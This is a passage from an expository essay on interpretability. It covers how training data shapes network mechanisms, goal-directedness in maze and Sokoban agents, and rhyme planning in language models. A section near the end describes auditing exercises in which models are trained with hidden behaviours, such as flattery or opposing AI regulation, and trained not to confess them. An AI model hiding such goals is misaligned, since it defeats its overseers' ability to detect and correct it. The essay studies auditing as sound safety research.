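The same kind of comparison could show whether fine-tuning, which is further training for a narrower purpose, gave an existing part a new function. A researcher would have to test what the part does in both the final network and a snapshot from before fine-tuning. With only the final weights, the researcher could easily miss the reuse.

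### Predicting the effect of different data

Retraining a model for every hypothesis is expensive, so some researchers estimate how its parts would respond to different data. *Susceptibilities*, which *Structural Inference* (2025) uses to infer a model's internal structure, measure this response. To calculate one, researchers make many small random changes to the weights of a single head, favouring changes that keep the loss low. They then compare the effect on the average loss with the effect on one token in one context:

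$$\chi=-\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta L,\;\ell-L)$$

Here $L$ is the average loss, $\Delta L$ is how far it has risen above its original value, and $\ell$ is the loss on the chosen token. Suppose three equally likely changes to the head raise the average loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the token's loss by 0, 0.3 and 0.6, so the token's loss rises more than the average whenever the head gets worse. The covariance is about 0.013, so $\chi$ is about −0.013. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) interprets a negative value as a sign that the head favours the token in that context, and a positive value as a sign that it suppresses the token.

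Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used susceptibilities to choose changes to the training data, then retrained models to test the predictions. In a language model with 3 million parameters, the susceptibilities linked repeated phrases to the induction heads. The researchers multiplied the loss on the relevant tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each setting. Multiplying by 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Higher multiples made them form sooner, and models trained with a multiple of 4 often had three induction heads, while ordinary models had one or two.

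In their second experiment, they trained small transformers to judge whether brackets were correctly nested. The training data contained no sequences like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a network could lower the loss equally well with either of two algorithms, checking the nesting or just counting the brackets.

Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would favour one algorithm over the other, and generated more of them. They trained 100 networks on each version of the data and tested them on the kind of sequence left out of training, where only networks that check nesting answer correctly. Average accuracy was 31% with the original data. Adding sequences that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets reduced it to 0.4%, with all 100 networks counting. Adding sequences with nearly equal numbers of opening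 and closing brackets raised it to about 50%. The researchers had meant this second change to make counting less favourable, but their measurements indicated that it worked by making nesting checks more favourable.

### What the history leaves open

The bracket networks also show why a mechanism's history can't establish what it will do on new inputs. Training on the original data rewarded counting brackets as much as checking their nesting, and different networks learned different rules. A researcher who knew every training example, and knew that a mechanism had formed because it lowered the loss on them, still couldn't tell how a particular network would judge "))((". They would have to run the network or work out the answer from its weights.

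A known training history gives some reason to expect one behaviour rather than another. Most of Wang and Murfet's networks learned counting, so it is a sensible guess for an untested network trained on the original data. But the guess is based on what networks trained that way usually learn, and this one may be an exception.

In principle, a network's history can be far more complete than any archaeological record. Researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. But developers of leading models seldom share their snapshots or training data, so most outside researchers rely on models such as Pythia or train their own. The largest model in the retraining experiments described here had 2.8 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of a leading model.

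Barez and colleagues note that a network may represent the same information along different directions at different points in training, so a feature found in one snapshot can't automatically be matched to one in another. Susceptibilities avoid this problem because they need only one snapshot, but calculating them requires text that resembles the training data, and outsiders may not know what that data was.

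## When is it justified to say that a mechanism serves a goal?

Induction heads form because they lower the training loss, but that doesn't mean the trained model has the goal of achieving a low loss. It continues to complete repeated phrases whether or not this is useful to anyone. To say that a mechanism serves a goal, a researcher also needs evidence that somebody or something has that goal.

Three claims are easy to confuse here:

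1. A part contributes to an outcome. Rain contributes to a full reservoir, though the rain isn't aiming at anything.
2. The system pursues the outcome, adjusting what it does so that the outcome comes about.
3. The system represents the outcome and chooses its actions by whether they lead to it.

### Dogs and thermostats

Two traditional signs of pursuing an outcome are reaching it from many starting points and getting back on course after a disturbance. A dog that wants to be in the garden heads for the back door from any room, and if someone shuts the door, it tries another way out.

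The usual objection is that a thermostat also produces the same result from different starting points and restores it after a disturbance. Suppose it turns the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C. In winter, a house that starts at 10°C warms to about 20°C, one that starts at 25°C cools to about 20°C, and either recovers after someone opens a window.

We could accept this and say that a thermostat has a goal of a minimal kind, which is harmless if nobody infers anything more from the word. Or we could require that a system have several ways of reaching its goal and switch between them, as the dog does to reach the garden. A thermostat doesn't meet this requirement, because if the boiler breaks it just keeps signalling for heat. A stricter requirement is that the system compares possible actions by their predicted results. The thermostat fails this too, even though its dial represents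 a temperature and turning the dial changes the temperature the house reaches. Being able to redirect a system by changing one internal setting therefore doesn't prove that the system chooses between actions.

It can also be unclear which outcome a system is pursuing. If someone holds a candle under a thermostat, the house gets cold, because the thermostat controls its own temperature, which normally matches that of the house. To find out which one it is, an experimenter has to create conditions in which the possible outcomes differ.

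### The cheese and the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region, so reaching the cheese also meant reaching that region. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

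In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the routes diverged, predicted which route it took with 82.4% accuracy. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has more than one goal and that the maze determines which it pursues, something no one could have learned by watching it in the training mazes.

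The researchers then looked at activations about halfway through the network. The architecture helped, because this kind of network keeps its activations in grids, called channels, that roughly match the maze's layout. They found by eye that 11 of the 128 channels were active where the cheese was. To test these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the network's preferred move changed at the point where the routes diverged. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

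Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the network towards the corresponding spot in the maze. But this didn't work for every spot, and moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers didn't find.

These experiments are good evidence that later parts of the network use the 11 channels to locate the cheese. They are weaker evidence for Mini and colleagues' claim that the channels represent a goal. If someone convinces a thirsty traveller that the well is to the north, she will walk north because her belief about the well has changed, even though she still wants the same thing. The edits to the maze network may have worked the same way. In another experiment, the researchers subtracted the difference that the cheese makes to the activations, and the network went to the cheese much less often. Their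 further tests suggest that this often amounted to hiding the cheese from the network. Adding the difference instead didn't make the network seek cheese any more than usual.

### Planning in a box-pushing game

The evidence that networks choose between actions is better for those that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The networks learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works.

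Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's activations which way the agent would next push a box off each square. When drawn on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

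To test whether the network acts on these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They changed its activations to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. When the routes were for the player to walk, the network then took the long route in 90 to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they changed. Changes of similar size in random directions did this in 28 to 34%. When the routes were for pushing a box, the network took the long route in 56 to 81% of attempts after the targeted changes and 4 to 32% after the random ones.

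The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct. Bush and colleagues show examples in which it seems to form a route, find it blocked and replace it. When they made the network wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate as it waited, as we would expect if it was searching for a solution.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the search from the weights of a similar network. They first used activations to label its channels and found that 59 of the 96 held planned paths. A "push right" channel, for example, would be active on every square where the network plans to push a box right. These labels made the weights between channels much easier to interpret.

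In an idealised example, a box is on the first square of a row and its target is on the fifth. The search for a route works like this:

1. The "push right" channel becomes active on square 1, where the box is, and on square 4, the last square before the target.
2. One set of weights extends the path forward from square 1 to square 2, and another extends it backward from square 4 to square 3. The two halves now meet.
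3. If there is a wall on square 3, the channel is negative there instead. The same weights spread the negative value back along the path and erase it, so another route can take over.
4. If two routes remain, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

Interventions supported this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Guided by their account, they also multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, which enabled the network to solve a 40-by-40 level even though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

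Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is an agentic "mesa-optimizer", a learned system that pursues a goal by reasoning internally. The term dates from 2019, when researchers had no example of such a system. The claim seems reasonable to me because the network searches back from its targets, discards blocked routes and acts on the one it selects.

The weights also show that the network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route's two halves meet sooner. A path's activation doesn't get weaker as the path gets longer. The researchers used this knowledge to make the network take a longer route. The network's behaviour alone could easily suggest that it values short routes, since training penalised it 0.1 points for every step.

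### Planning a rhyme

Language models may plan too, though over much shorter distances. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes planning from improvisation with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A model that improvises writes the second line word by word and looks for a rhyme when it reaches the end, while one that plans chooses the rhyme first and writes a line that leads to it.

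Researchers at Anthropic found signs of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The line normally ended with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended with "a powerful habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model wrote 25 other poems, and it ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. It reached that word through a different line in each poem, and reaching the same end by different means is the first traditional mark of pursuing an outcome. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

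Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and to produce earlier words that fit it (backward planning). For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" should output "an" if it is about to output "accountant".

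Of the five Qwen-3 models Hanna and Ameisen analysed most closely, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Removing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had got it wrong. The effect was much weaker when they kept all the other features fixed, so most of it passes through intermediate steps. This is evidence against the possibility that the features only raise the score of "an" directly, without any planning.

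The same models did little backward planning for rhymes. Changing the features for a rhyme's sound at the end of the first line could make the larger models switch to a new rhyme, with up to about 40% accuracy. To test whether a model had prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen took the second lines it wrote with and without the change and removed the last word of each. They then had the model complete both lines while still steering it towards the new rhyme, and it was about equally likely to produce that rhyme in either case. The change had altered the earlier words, but not in a way that made the new rhyme more likely.

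Information about a rhyme can also be present early without being used there. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined the line break after the first line in three families of models. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced these activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did and kept using the last word of the first line.

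Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyming word to the line break. Replacing the output of any one head had no measurable effect, but replacing what all five carried from the rhyming word produced the other rhyme 57% of the time.

Almost all the evidence about rhymes comes from activations and interventions. The weights helped Hanna and Ameisen label features, by showing which words each feature directly makes more likely. The goals are also very modest, since a plan to end a line with "rabbit" lasts only until the model has written the line. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing "an" and for rhyming, and suggest that models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time. A planned rhyme is therefore little reason to expect a model to have long-term plans.

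### Auditing models for hidden goals

Safety researchers are more interested in goals that last across many conversations. To practise finding them, they train a hidden goal or habit into a model and ask an auditor to identify it. In an exercise that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025, the hidden goal involved 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), some teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

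Anthropic later gave the same challenge to AI agents, which found the hidden goal. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that used interpretability tools to hypothesise that a model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by checking the model's behaviour.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. The researchers trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model, made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

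The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The most useful extra tool, which doesn't look inside the model, had the model continue many varied pieces of plain text and raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that do look inside helped mainly with models trained on documents and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. For those models, they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of these tools, which steered models towards honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

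An auditor who has the weights from before the hidden training can compare them with the final ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the strongest direction in their difference. This made the hidden behaviour much easier to find in AuditBench models trained on documents, but hardly helped with those trained on conversations. The method starts from structure, but it also relies on part of the model's history because it needs the earlier weights.

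Another approach uses further training as a test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training 3 to 25% of a model's parameters on a behaviour made it more prominent in models that already had it than in models that didn't. Training too many parameters removed the difference, presumably because any model can then learn the behaviour from scratch.

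An auditor in these exercises gets a point for identifying what the organisers trained into the model, which isn't necessarily a goal. A model that flatters users may be pursuing their approval, or it may just have a habit of writing compliments. To tell the difference, an auditor could create situations where compliments annoy the user and see whether the model finds another way to please them. AuditBench calls its targets "behaviours", and a correct guess shows that the auditor has found a behaviour.

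### A ladder of claims

The distinctions in these cases can be arranged into ordered levels. This ordering is a synthesis, not a published standard. In it, X stands for what a researcher thinks the part does.

| Rung | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The part can do X | A calculation from the weights, or a test on chosen inputs |
| 2 | It does X on real inputs | Activations on a representative sample of inputs |
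| 3 | Behaviour depends on its doing X | Interventions that change X and little else, compared with similar changes to other parts |
| 4 | Other parts use its output as X | Changes to the output that alter later parts in the way X predicts |
| 5 | It was formed or kept because of X | Snapshots from training, and retraining in which X brings no benefit |
| 6 | X serves goal G | Evidence that the network or its users pursue G rather than something that usually accompanies it, and that X contributes to G |

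The order of the rungs is partly a convention. A part can serve a goal that had nothing to do with its formation, so someone who accepts a goal-contribution account of function can go directly from rung 4 to rung 6. The contribution also doesn't have to be frequent. Dong and Piccinini point out in *Rethinking Functions* that very few sperm ever fertilise an egg, but when sperm do contribute to reproduction, they almost always do it by fertilising an egg.

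Evidence up to rung 4 supports the claim that the path channels in Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban network store plans for getting boxes onto targets. The weights show that the channels can hold a path and extend it (rung 1), and on ordinary levels their activations predict moves many steps ahead (rung 2). Erasing what the channels stored made the network fail many more levels, and in 86.3% of cases, changing the box channels made it take a different move that the researchers had chosen (rung 3). Other channels convert the planned path into the next move. When the researchers removed the weights through which two rival routes suppress each other, both routes stayed active, as the account predicts (rung 4).

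The evidence for rung 5 is suggestive. Bush and colleagues took snapshots of their network during training and found that it began to benefit from extra thinking time as its plans became easier to detect. This would make sense if the plans formed because they helped to solve levels, but another change could have caused both. A better test would be to retrain the network on levels so easy that planning brings no advantage and see whether path channels still form.

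Bush and colleagues also provide some evidence for rung 6 by showing that their network changes its plans when walls appear or disappear in the middle of a level. But training rewarded the network for putting boxes on targets, and its plans normally lead there, so it is hard to tell whether the target squares themselves set the goal. A researcher could test this by adding the activations for a target to an empty square. If the network then searched back from that square and pushed a box onto it, that would be good evidence that these activations determine where the network tries to put boxes.
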